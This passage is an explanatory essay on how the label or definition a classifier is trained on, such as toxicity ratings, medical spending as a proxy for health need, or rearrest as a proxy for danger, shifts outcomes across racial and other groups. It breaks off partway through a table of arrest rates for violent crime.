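# How a classifier's definition of a disputed concept decides it for different groups of people

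## What a classifier learns, and how a definition gets into it

A classifier is a procedure that assigns cases to categories. Banks use classifiers to separate likely from unlikely repayers, hospitals use them to pick out patients for extra care, and online platforms use them to find comments that break their rules. Most classifiers now in use are learned, which means that a computer program works out the sorting rule from examples that people have already sorted. Before people can sort the examples, someone has to decide what each category covers. Sometimes this is easy, since whether a borrower repaid is a matter of record. It is harder for toxicity, health need or political bias, because people disagree about what belongs in the category, and sometimes whole groups disagree with each other. The classifier still needs a single definition, which its operators apply to everybody.

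The *target concept* is what a classifier is supposed to detect or predict, as people ordinarily speak of it. The *operational definition* is the procedure used to decide which cases count. For example, toxicity is a target concept, and one operational definition of it is "at least half of the people paid to read this comment ticked the box marked toxic."

### Examples, labels, scores and thresholds

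Developers usually build a classifier by supervised learning. They collect training examples, each of which pairs a description of a case with a *label*, the recorded answer for that case. For a comment filter, the description is the comment's text and the label is "toxic" or "not toxic". A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers in a formula until its outputs on the examples are close to the labels. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives least squares as a simple case. With x for the description and y for the label, written as 1 or 0, the algorithm looks for the formula r that minimizes the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all examples. This sum compares the formula's outputs with the labels, not with the target concept, so a formula that reproduces every label gets a perfect score whatever the labels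 record.

The formula usually produces a score, ideally the probability that a case with this description has the label 1. To turn the score into a decision, the developer sets a *threshold*, the score above which a case counts as an instance of the target concept. Body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is also a score, although its formula wasn't learned from data. A doctor who treats people with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is using 30 as a threshold.

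The right threshold for hiding a comment depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a comment has probability p of being toxic. Hiding it does harm a if it is not toxic, and leaving it up does harm b if it is. The expected harm is (1 − p)a from hiding the comment and pb from leaving it up, so hiding does less harm on average whenever p exceeds a/(a + b). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If wrongly hiding a comment is three times as bad as wrongly leaving one up, the threshold rises to three quarters. The training data do not contain a and b, so somebody has to choose them, and the person whose comment is hidden may well choose different values from the person it insults.

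Developers commonly report a classifier's accuracy, the share of cases in which its output matches the label. They compute it on examples kept out of training.

### Language models that grade

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can do the same job without a labelled training set for the task. The developer writes instructions ("answer yes if the following text is hate speech, which means ..."), adds the text, and records the answer. A language model used this way is a *grader model*, a classifier with at least part of its operational definition in the instructions. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe how developers usually check one. Several people rate the same items, the developers combine the ratings into a single "gold label" per item, and they count a high rate of agreement with the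 gold labels as good performance. Developers who check a grader this way therefore rely on human labels, even if they used none to build it.

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave three language models competing definitions of six concepts, taken from published studies and codebooks, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. As a control, they reworded some definitions without changing their content. Switching definitions changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as rewording did. For assassination, the Global Terrorism Database's definition and the Red Cross definition of targeted killing produced different labels on 48% to 64% of the same news texts, depending on the model. Labels changed least for hate speech, but still by more than rewording could explain.

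The models do respond to the definition they receive, but their labels also depend on the choice of model and how the task is set up. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) kept the definitions fixed and tested seven models, showing tweets singly or six at a time, having hate speech and offensive language judged together or separately, and either requesting a confidence score or not. On the same 3,000 tweets, the share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. The choice of model made the largest difference, with GPT-5.4 averaging 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. Some of the operational definition probably comes from a model's earlier training, where nobody can inspect it as they could a sentence in a prompt.

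### Four levels between a concept and a number

Social scientists have long had to turn ideas such as democracy into numbers, and they have a scheme for keeping track of the steps. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, adapt it from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It has four levels, and a person's height is enough to illustrate them. (The complications about height come from Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*.)

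The *background concept* is the range of things people mean by a word. "How tall someone is" might include their shoes and hair, and for a wheelchair user it might mean sitting height. The *systematized concept* is one explicit version chosen from that range, here the length from the soles of the bare feet to the top of the head of a person standing erect. The *measurement instrument* is whatever produces the numbers, here a height rod, the instructions to the nurse who reads it, and a rule that the nurse takes three readings and averages them. The *measurement*, or score, is the resulting number, such as 171 centimetres.

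A complaint about the final number can be about the instrument or about the version of the concept it measures. If the nurse held the rod at an angle, the instrument was at fault, and everyone will agree on that once they know. If a wheelchair user objects that standing height is useless to the person designing their kitchen, a better rod will not help, because they object to the version of height that somebody chose. Wallach and colleagues call disputes over the chosen version conceptual and disputes over the instrument operational. They count classifiers, guidelines for raters and aggregation rules as instruments, and argue that machine learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument.

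*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the temptation to let crowdworkers label examples by their own implicit understanding of a concept and then let the trained classifier stand in for a definition. That leaves no explicit definition for anyone to dispute. The researchers tried having a language model draft explicit ones. One draft defines hate-based rhetoric as text that refers to a target group and conveys a hate expression toward it. It lists what counts as a group (including religion, disability and caste) and as an expression (a slur, a negative stereotype, a comparison to animals or disease). A reader can at least ask why caste is included. But the expert who assessed the drafts gave this one 1 out of 5 for clarity, the same mark as a version the researchers had transcribed from earlier published work.

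### Where the definition enters

In practice a definition gets into a classifier through several separate decisions, and different people may take them at different times.

The developer first needs an outcome to use as the label. Often no record of the target concept exists, so the developer substitutes a recorded quantity, called a *proxy*. An employer looking for good sales staff may train a classifier to predict sales figures, and "good" then means having high sales. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, which understates the status of a wealthy artist with a low income. They also discuss American school districts that use changes in pupils' test scores as a proxy for a teacher's effectiveness. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 in one year and 96 in the next.

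Where no suitable record exists, developers pay *raters* to supply labels, and the choice of raters matters because different people notice different things. For text that demeans social groups, Wallach and colleagues consider sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, and crowdworkers, who are probably the cheapest. Someone with a disability may point out that calling disabled people "inspirational" can be demeaning, which a rater who has never been demeaned in this way could easily miss.

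The wording of the question also affects the labels. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four simple invented codes, covering office clothes, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and forum comments. Some participants read the code and said whether a picture or text broke it. Others never saw the code and only said whether certain features were present, such as a large dog, and the researchers inferred a violation whenever a participant ticked a forbidden feature. The share of people finding a violation differed between the two methods by about 10 percentage points on average for clothes and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs, although the methods should logically agree. The factual questions mostly produced more violations, and classifiers trained on the factual answers found more violations than human judges did in all four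 settings. A developer who buys cheap factual labels and applies a rule to them has therefore, in effect, adopted a stricter code.

When several raters judge the same comment, an *aggregation* rule has to combine their answers into one label. A majority vote is common, but a platform could also count a comment as toxic if any rater objects, or use the proportion of raters who object as the label.

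Some developers use reference examples instead of case-by-case judgments. They train a classifier to tell a collection of texts they regard as good from ordinary web pages, and treat resemblance to the collection as quality. Worked examples in a grader model's instructions can have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

The last step is setting the threshold, which Guerdan and colleagues call a "policy determination". In Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments rated for toxicity, the threshold is one half. Moving it changes which comments count as toxic, even though the written definition stays the same.

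### Contested concepts and their neighbours

A *contested concept* is one whose proper application people dispute because they hold different values, even when they agree on the facts. Democracy is a standard example. Väyrynen, in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, lists majority rule, self-government and the equal right to seek office among its possible components. Two people can know everything there is to know about a country's institutions and still disagree about how democratic it is, because they weigh those components differently. (Philosophers dispute how special this is; Väyrynen argues that "painful", which is not a value word, also has components that people can weigh in different ways.)

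Vagueness and ambiguity can look like disputes over a concept. A vague word has no sharp boundary. "Large" is vague when applied to a dog, but a landlord can define it in the lease as "over 20 kilograms", and a tenant who dislikes the limit will rarely say that the landlord has misunderstood what "large" means. An ambiguous word or instruction has more than one reading, and its author can usually say which one they meant. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, mention a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't make clear whether it covers quoting such language in a lesson.

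A *proxy error* is a mismatch between a label and a target concept whose meaning people agree on. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch investigation of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit whose software added up the wages a claimant received in a rolling one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose money as a result. People agree on what monthly income means, but the software measured it badly.

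Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control where raters have misunderstood the task, clearer wording where the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation where raters hold different values. They concede that ambiguity can be hard to separate from a difference in values. For example, an instruction that a chatbot should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood" is ambiguous, but nobody can make it precise without favoring one idea of equality over others.

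A classifier can err more for one group than another even when its definition is not contested. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do it more often and by more, according to a study that Jacobs and Wallach cite. That error depends on gender, but it could be corrected with a tape measure. A rough test for a contested definition is whether the parties would still disagree if they had perfect records. The welfare claimant and the ministry would not, but two readers who understand the same comment in the same way and differ over whether it is toxic would, because the comment in front of them is already a perfect record.

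### Ten raters and one label

Here is an invented example of that last situation. Ten raters judge one type of comment, such as a joke about a religious custom. They all read it carefully and understand both the joke and the question. The seven raters from group A find it acceptable, and the three from group B find it toxic, so the majority label is "not toxic". A classifier trained on such labels learns to output "not toxic" for every comment of this type, and it scores 100% on a test set of 1,000 of them labelled the same way. If the developer had hired three raters from A and seven from B, and each group had judged as before, the majority label would have been "toxic".

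| Share of cases in which the classifier agrees with | Trained on 7 from A, 3 from B | Trained on 3 from A, 7 from B |
|---|---|---|
| the majority label of its own pool | 100% | 100% |
| raters from group A | 100% | 0% |
| raters from group B | 0% | 100% |
| all ten raters in its own pool, on average | 70% | 70% |

The two classifiers contradict each other on every comment, and both have perfect accuracy.

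Hiring more raters is the usual way to make labels more reliable, but it makes things worse for group B. If a developer draws three raters at random for each comment from a large pool that is 70% A and 30% B, members of B will hold the majority on 21.6% of comments. With eleven raters per comment, the figure falls to 7.8%. The labels become more consistent, but they consistently record group A's view. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. That may be right about the pools developers actually hire, but the same arithmetic works against any group that is outnumbered in the pool.

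A realistic test set would also contain many easy comments alongside the disputed ones. If the disputed comments make up 5% of the set and the classifier is right about everything else, it scores 95% even when audited against group B's own judgments. That looks like a good score with a little noise, but the remaining 5% is everything group B objects to.

Real data are messier. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three did not all agree on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels was 69% accurate overall, with 80% accuracy on unanimous posts and 58% on disputed ones. On the disputed posts, it matched a dissenting rater 29% of the time. The disputes between "hate speech" and "offensive"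 do not seem to come mainly from carelessness. The raters had highlighted the words that justified their choice, and in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words marked by either rater were marked by both. But with three raters per post and no information about who they were, the data cannot show whether the disagreement is between groups, as in the invented case, or only between individuals.

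Grader models have the same problem, because developers check them against the same kind of label. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate toxicity in Civil Comments. The grader that scored best on the usual agreement checks performed 34% worse than the one they selected by a method that allows an item to have more than one reasonable rating.

A classifier's accuracy is how often its output agrees with the labels. Calculating accuracy means assuming the labels are correct, so the result cannot be evidence that they are. A developer who wants such evidence has to look outside the labels, for instance at whether the classifier's scores relate to other things as the target concept should. This could expose a bad proxy for something people agree on more easily than it could show whether group A or group B is right about the joke.

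## Health need measured by medical spending

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined software that hospitals used to find patients with serious health needs. The software scored patients by predicting how much their care would cost. The researchers compared these scores with hospital records of how ill the patients were, and found that Black patients had to be considerably sicker than White patients to get the same score.

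### The program and its score

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive and places are limited, so hospitals buy software to help choose patients for them. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The tool in the study was Impact Pro, made by Optum, which belongs to the insurance company UnitedHealth Group.

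At the large academic hospital in the study, every patient received a risk score once a year. The hospital automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for enrollment in the program. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them. The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of whom had insurance.

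The software used the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Its makers deliberately left out race. They trained it to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, as a proxy for health need. A patient counted as being in great need if their predicted spending was in the top 3%.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

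A score is *calibrated* across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. With R for the score, Y for the outcome and E for the average, this means

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

Someone has to decide what Y is. Obermeyer and colleagues tried both cost and illness.

The score was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, medical spending in the following year was $5,147 per Black patient and $4,995 per White patient. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who looked only at spending would probably have approved the software.

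The score was badly calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients with the same score, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier studies, the researchers estimate that a difference in blood sugar of that size corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

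Both results are possible because the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The gap was $1,144 when the patients had the same specific illnesses.

Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,500 of spending a year in one group and $2,000 in the other. A perfect predictor of spending will give the same score, $10,000, to a patient in the first group with four illnesses and a patient in the second group with five. More data or a better learning algorithm can't fix this, because the prediction is already perfect. Leaving out race doesn't fix it either, because the inputs include last year's costs, which already reflect the second group's lower spending.

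The gap is easy to miss in simple averages because Black patients in the sample had higher medical costs than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540. But they also had more active illnesses, 1.90 on average against 1.20.

The study could not determine why spending on Black patients was lower. Insured patients may still lack transport, child care or time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. Black patients also had less spending on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if treatment often came late.

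### Three labels for the same patients

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, without using race, on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year.

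The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

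Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar across outcomes. That is a little generous, since the top group chosen by the model trained on conditions accounts for about a quarter less of the total cost than the group chosen by the model trained on cost. Still, any of the three models would look respectable to a buyer, even though the Black share of the top group is nearly twice as high under the model trained on conditions as under the model trained on cost.

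The study's most quoted figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a different exercise. Black patients made up 17.7% of those whom the original software placed above the 97th percentile. The researchers swapped a White patient above that line with a Black patient below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill, at which point 46.5% of the group above the line was Black. The exercise illustrates the size of the gap. It uses patients' actual conditions in the year being predicted, which no hospital knows in advance, and it only replaces White patients with Black ones. A hospital that retrained its software on chronic conditions should expect a share closer to the 26.7% in the table.

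Enrollment did not depend on the score alone, so doctors could have corrected its bias, but they hardly did. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each score level, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had taken the patients with the worst predicted health at each level, the figure would have been 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but they report a P value of 0.83 for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%, so that difference could easily be chance.

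### After publication

Before publishing, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then replaced only the cost label, using an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The difference fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of this was to be expected, since they had added health to the label and then measured success by health. Still, the change took little work, and they planned to build on it in a future version of the product.

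New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on October 25, 2019, telling it to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The company added that the score was only one of many factors that should go into choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes an industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, who similarly asked whether the fault was in the tool or in how one medical center had used it.

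The enrollment figures are a fairly good answer to the point about doctors, at least for this hospital, where doctors' judgment barely changed the outcome. Burghard's question is harder to dismiss, because the manufacturer's national data confirmed the gap between score and illness but did not show that other hospitals relied on the score in the same way. In 2020 the news site STAT reported that multiple algorithms in hospitals across the country caused the problem, according to a summary by the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2020), *Healthcare software algorithms inadvertently infuse racism into care*.

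Some health systems began to check their own software. The University of Chicago's business school founded an initiative to help them in November 2019. Its director told UChicago News, in *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*, that it had needed little outreach because "people came to us." The group later published its method in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021). *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* calls a mismatch between what an algorithm should predict and what it does predict *label choice bias*. In the group's work with dozens of organizations, this bias was far more common than an algorithm that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups.

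One test for label choice bias starts with written statements of the actual target, which is the variable the algorithm predicts, and the ideal target, which depends on the decision the score is for. In the worked example, the head of the team using the score can say only that it predicts "risk", and the reader has to go through the developer's promotional materials to learn that risk means cost. The auditor then sorts patients into bins by score and calculates each group's average for the ideal target in each bin. If the averages differ at the score where the decision falls, one group has to be needier than the other to get the same help. The usual check, calibration for the actual target, cannot detect this problem, so a good result may give false reassurance.

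The test led one of the group's partners, a medical center, to examine the Emergency Severity Index. Nearly every American emergency department uses this index to decide who is seen first, and it is based partly on a forecast of how many resources a patient will use. Emergency doctors and nurses listed conditions they would not want to miss, and judged by that list, the index did much better for White patients than for Black patients. Another partner wanted to find people with uncontrolled diabetes. A common method treats anyone without a blood sugar test as if their result were low. The partner instead trained its model only on people who had been tested, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to untested people with high scores. In early results, the model disproportionately flagged patients of color and people in poorer neighborhoods.

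New York's Department of Financial Services later issued general guidance to insurers in a July 2024 letter. According to Newsday, the letter requires them to assess AI systems for discrimination and to look for a less biased alternative if a system affects one group disproportionately. The letter is about whom insurers cover and what they charge, so it does not apply to how a hospital chooses patients for extra nursing.

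### The case for predicting cost

UnitedHealth's defense has some basis. Care management programs exist partly to save money. The patients in the study were covered by contracts that made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care, so it had an interest in knowing who would be expensive. Spending is also well measured and available for every insured patient, whereas there is no single agreed measure of health. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the manufacturer's choice reasonable on these grounds.

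The financial argument supports a different label, however. According to the evidence they cite, care management does not reduce spending overall. It mainly prevents sudden deterioration that ends in a hospital stay, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A manager who wants savings should therefore look for costs the program can prevent, and total cost includes a great deal that no nurse could prevent, such as a planned operation. Avoidable cost would be the better label, and it raises the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. (It is not a clean measure either. Black patients in the sample went to emergency rooms almost twice as often as White patients and to outpatient clinics less often, so avoidable cost may partly record a lack of ordinary care.)

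For a program meant to help patients with complex health needs, total cost looks like a proxy error. The rough test from the previous section was whether the parties would still disagree if they had perfect records. It is hard to imagine a hospital manager with a perfect record of everyone's illnesses arguing that a patient needs less care because she has received less. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) makes the related point that a conventional validity check would have passed cost as a measure of how much care people use. Cost does measure that, and the mistake was treating it as a measure of how much care they need.

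Some systems really are supposed to predict cost. Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, pays private insurers more for members whom it expects to be expensive, so that insurers have less reason to avoid them. The expected cost comes from a formula called the Hierarchical Condition Category score, or HCC. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, built a replacement called Franklin, using the same inputs of age, sex and diagnosis codes. On records from about four million people, Franklin explained 44% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, against 15% for HCC. (For cost in dollars, where a few enormous bills dominate, the improvement was only from 11.0% to 12.1%.)

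The better model put many more Black and Hispanic people in the tenth of members with the lowest predicted costs.

| Share of each group in the lowest-cost tenth | Predicted by HCC | Predicted by Franklin | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.1% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Hispanic | 12.2% | 22.9% | 23.1% |
| White | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Franklin predicts almost exactly who will have low spending. HCC was too crude to reveal the pattern, because 47% of members have no diagnosis that counts in its formula and are scored on age and sex alone. These figures do not control for illness, so they cannot show how much of the difference is due to undertreatment. But Shenfeld and colleagues note that minority patients are known to have lower spending at similar levels of clinical risk, and they warn that a more accurate model may not improve payment or care for them. Even where cost is the intended target,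 Medicare could pay insurers less to cover people who already get too little care. If a hospital used such a score to choose patients for extra help, the greater accuracy would probably make the 2019 problem worse.

### Need as illness and need as benefit

The number of chronic conditions is a better label for need than spending, but it is also an operational definition, and it counts an underactive thyroid the same as heart failure. In the 2019 sample, an underactive thyroid was more common among White patients, while heart failure, kidney failure and complicated diabetes were more common among Black patients. Weighting the conditions by severity would therefore probably widen the gap between the counts of 4.8 for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients.

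The count also depends on who gets a diagnosis. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking several measures of health, because patients who never see a doctor have no diagnoses. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the records miss. They used UK Biobank, a research project that took blood from every volunteer whether or not a doctor had asked for a test. Among 186,449 participants, 19% of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for poor kidney function and 62% for anemia. When they trained models to find undiagnosed people, the models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer than those trained on the blood tests.

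One abnormal blood test is not a diagnosis, and some of these people had mild or temporary problems. Among participants with anemia who were retested some years later and still had no record, only 26% remained in the anemic range.

The British records unexpectedly missed anemia less often in disadvantaged groups. Doctors recorded it within five years more often for non-white participants than for white ones, by 14 percentage points, and more often for the most deprived fifth than for the least deprived, by 11 points. Severity did not explain either difference. So a count of diagnoses does not necessarily understate illness in disadvantaged groups, and it may overstate it for some diseases and in some countries. These findings don't overturn the American result, which also appeared in blood pressure and blood sugar, but they make the exact size of the gap in chronic conditions less certain.

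A deeper objection to counting illnesses is that the sickest patients may not be the ones a program can help. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the whole approach assumes they are. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose care will be very expensive but who can gain almost nothing from a care coordinator. Someone who has just started insulin, or whose insurer has refused to pay for a prescription, might gain a lot.

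Researchers compared two ways of prioritizing 9,266 patients in Washington State who had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. All were in the top 30% for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One set of clinics kept contacting patients in order of that risk. The other switched to an order based on predicted benefit, the estimated amount by which the program would reduce a patient's risk. When the researchers ranked the same patients both ways, the top thirds of the two lists overlapped by only 20.4%, no more than two unrelated rankings would. The benefit ranking placed people with newer diagnoses, fewer illnesses and more trouble with insurance or food higher.

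Clinics using the benefit ranking had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than expected, a reduction of about half from the baseline of 187.5. The program contacted only 31% of the patients, and the reduction of 208.4 among them accounts for roughly 64 of the 92.4. The rest would have to come from people who never took part, so some difference between the clinics other than the ranking probably contributed. The health system and the care management company chose which clinics would switch, without randomizing, and all but one of the researchers work for that company.

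The change in who comes first is better established than the change in hospital visits, but better records would not settle which list is right. Two doctors could agree on how ill each patient is and how much the program would help, and still disagree about whether the last place should go to the patient who is worst off or the one who would gain most. "Benefit" also needs a definition. Here it meant fewer emergency visits and hospital stays, which is also how the company earns its money. A patient whose pain eased but who went to hospital just as often would not count as having benefited.

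So the 2019 case involves both a proxy error and an underlying dispute about what counts as need. In the label experiment, switching from total cost to avoidable cost raised the Black share of the top group by 6.9 percentage points. Switching from avoidable cost to chronic conditions raised it by another 5.7 points, though a hospital could defend either of those two labels in good faith.

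## Danger to the public measured by rearrest

Obermeyer and colleagues could check a cost score against diagnoses and blood tests because the hospital had both on file. Criminal courts have no comparable records. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person will harm anyone, but no database lists the crimes the police never learned about. Developers therefore train risk tools to predict something that police and courts do record, usually a new arrest.

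### What the tools predict

American courts use risk tools before trial, at sentencing and at parole. Depending on the tool, they predict a new arrest for any crime, a new arrest for a violent crime, a new conviction or a missed court date. Developers must also choose how long to follow people. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* tests PATTERN, a tool for federal prisoners, against recidivism (reoffending that appears in official records) over one, two and three years. Predicting convictions instead of arrests leaves out the arrests that prosecutors drop, but convictions also depend on plea bargains and on how busy prosecutors are, and they can come long after the crime.

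The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a widely used pretrial tool from Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropic organization. According to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the researchers who built it gathered 1,515,051 cases and kept the 746,525 in which the court had released the defendant before trial. Nobody knows what the other defendants would have done if released. From 960 possible risk factors, the researchers picked the nine that best predicted a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. All nine come from the defendant's age, current charge and record.

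Lovins and Magnuson explain in *Evidence to Move Forward* (2026) that each factor adds points. In the score for a new arrest, being 22 or younger adds 2 points, a pending charge adds 3 and a past misdemeanor conviction adds 1. A 21-year-old with all of these has 6 of 13 possible points, which converts to 4 on a six-point scale. Violence has only a yes-or-no flag, which becomes a yes at 4 of 7 possible points.

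### The period and the list of offenses

Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) counts a new arrest when a person on pretrial release is arrested, or receives a citation or summons, for any offense that can carry jail or prison. The definition does not require a conviction. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) called the same outcome "new criminal activity" and expressly included traffic offenses that can carry jail. A driver who receives a summons for one of these offenses gets the same label as someone arrested for murder.

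The period runs from release to the end of the case, so its length depends on the court. If a defendant has a steady 3% chance of arrest each month, the chance of at least one arrest is 3% in a case that takes a month and 31% in a case that takes a year. Ending the period with the case suits a judge, who is accountable for what defendants do while their cases are open, but a neighbor would presumably care just as much about the month after the verdict.

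Arnold Ventures supplied a general definition for violent arrests, which covers causing or attempting to cause physical injury by force. Each jurisdiction then turns the definition into a list of crimes, which many find hard, according to *Violent Offense List Office Hour*, a notice from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the organization that supports users of the PSA. In Arizona, the Pima County prosecutor's office asked to add more crimes to the state's list. Officials agreed that two of them, unlawful mutilation and depositing explosives, fitted the definition, and the Arizona Supreme Court added both in *Administrative Order No. 2020-29* (2020). The list already contained negligent homicide, although crimes of negligence usually don't count as violent, according to Arizona's manual.

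California's current list, CPOC's *Public Safety Assessment Tool (PSA) Violent Offense Flag* (September 2025), includes stalking, vehicular manslaughter, threatening a witness and intimidating voters. Utah's 2018 definitions exclude threats and harassment. Suppose police arrest a 20-year-old for threatening a witness while an earlier charge is pending. California's list counts the threat as a violent offense, which adds 2 points toward the violence flag, plus another because the defendant is under 21. The pending charge brings the total to 4, which triggers the flag. Where threats do not count as violent, the same defendant has 1 point and no flag.

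APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) explains maximizing community well-being and safety as minimizing "the likelihood of a person's rearrest." Taken literally, this means a town would become safer if its police stopped making arrests. APPR's *How the PSA Works* describes the tool more carefully, as estimating whether people will remain "arrest-free".

### From offense to arrest

Leaving wrongful arrests aside, and supposing that nobody commits more than one offense during the period,

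chance of arrest = chance of offending × chance of arrest given an offense.

If two people each have a 30% chance of offending, their chances of rearrest still depend on where they live. Where the first lives, police arrest half of all offenders, so that person's chance of rearrest is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%. Where the second lives, police arrest a quarter, so the chance is 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5%. A tool that estimates the chance of rearrest perfectly will give the first person twice the score of the second. If the court's threshold for high risk is 10%, only the first person is above it.

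The scores can even rank people in the wrong order. Someone in the first area with a 20% chance of offending has a 10% chance of arrest, while the person in the second area, who is more likely to offend, has only a 7.5% chance of arrest. As with medical spending, an auditor who checks the scores against the labels will find nothing wrong.

Wrongful arrests add a second term to the formula: the chance of not offending × the chance of arrest without an offense. Suppose police wrongly arrest 4% of the people who don't offend in the first of the two places and 1% in the second. The chance of rearrest rises by 2.8 percentage points to 17.8% in the first, and by 0.7 points to 8.2% in the second. This term is largest for the people least likely to offend. Someone in the first of the two places who would never commit a crime still has a 4% chance of rearrest, and a tool that predicts rearrest accurately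 will count that 4% as risk.

### Arrest rates for violent crime

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) write in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that ample evidence shows members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offenses, where police often decide whom to stop. They studied arrests for violent crime, which many researchers regard as the safer label. They used an FBI database in which police agencies describe the incidents they know about, including the race of the victim and the offender and whether an arrest followed. The sample covers about 3.5 million incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

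| Crime | Incidents | Arrest rate for White offenders | Arrest rate for Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
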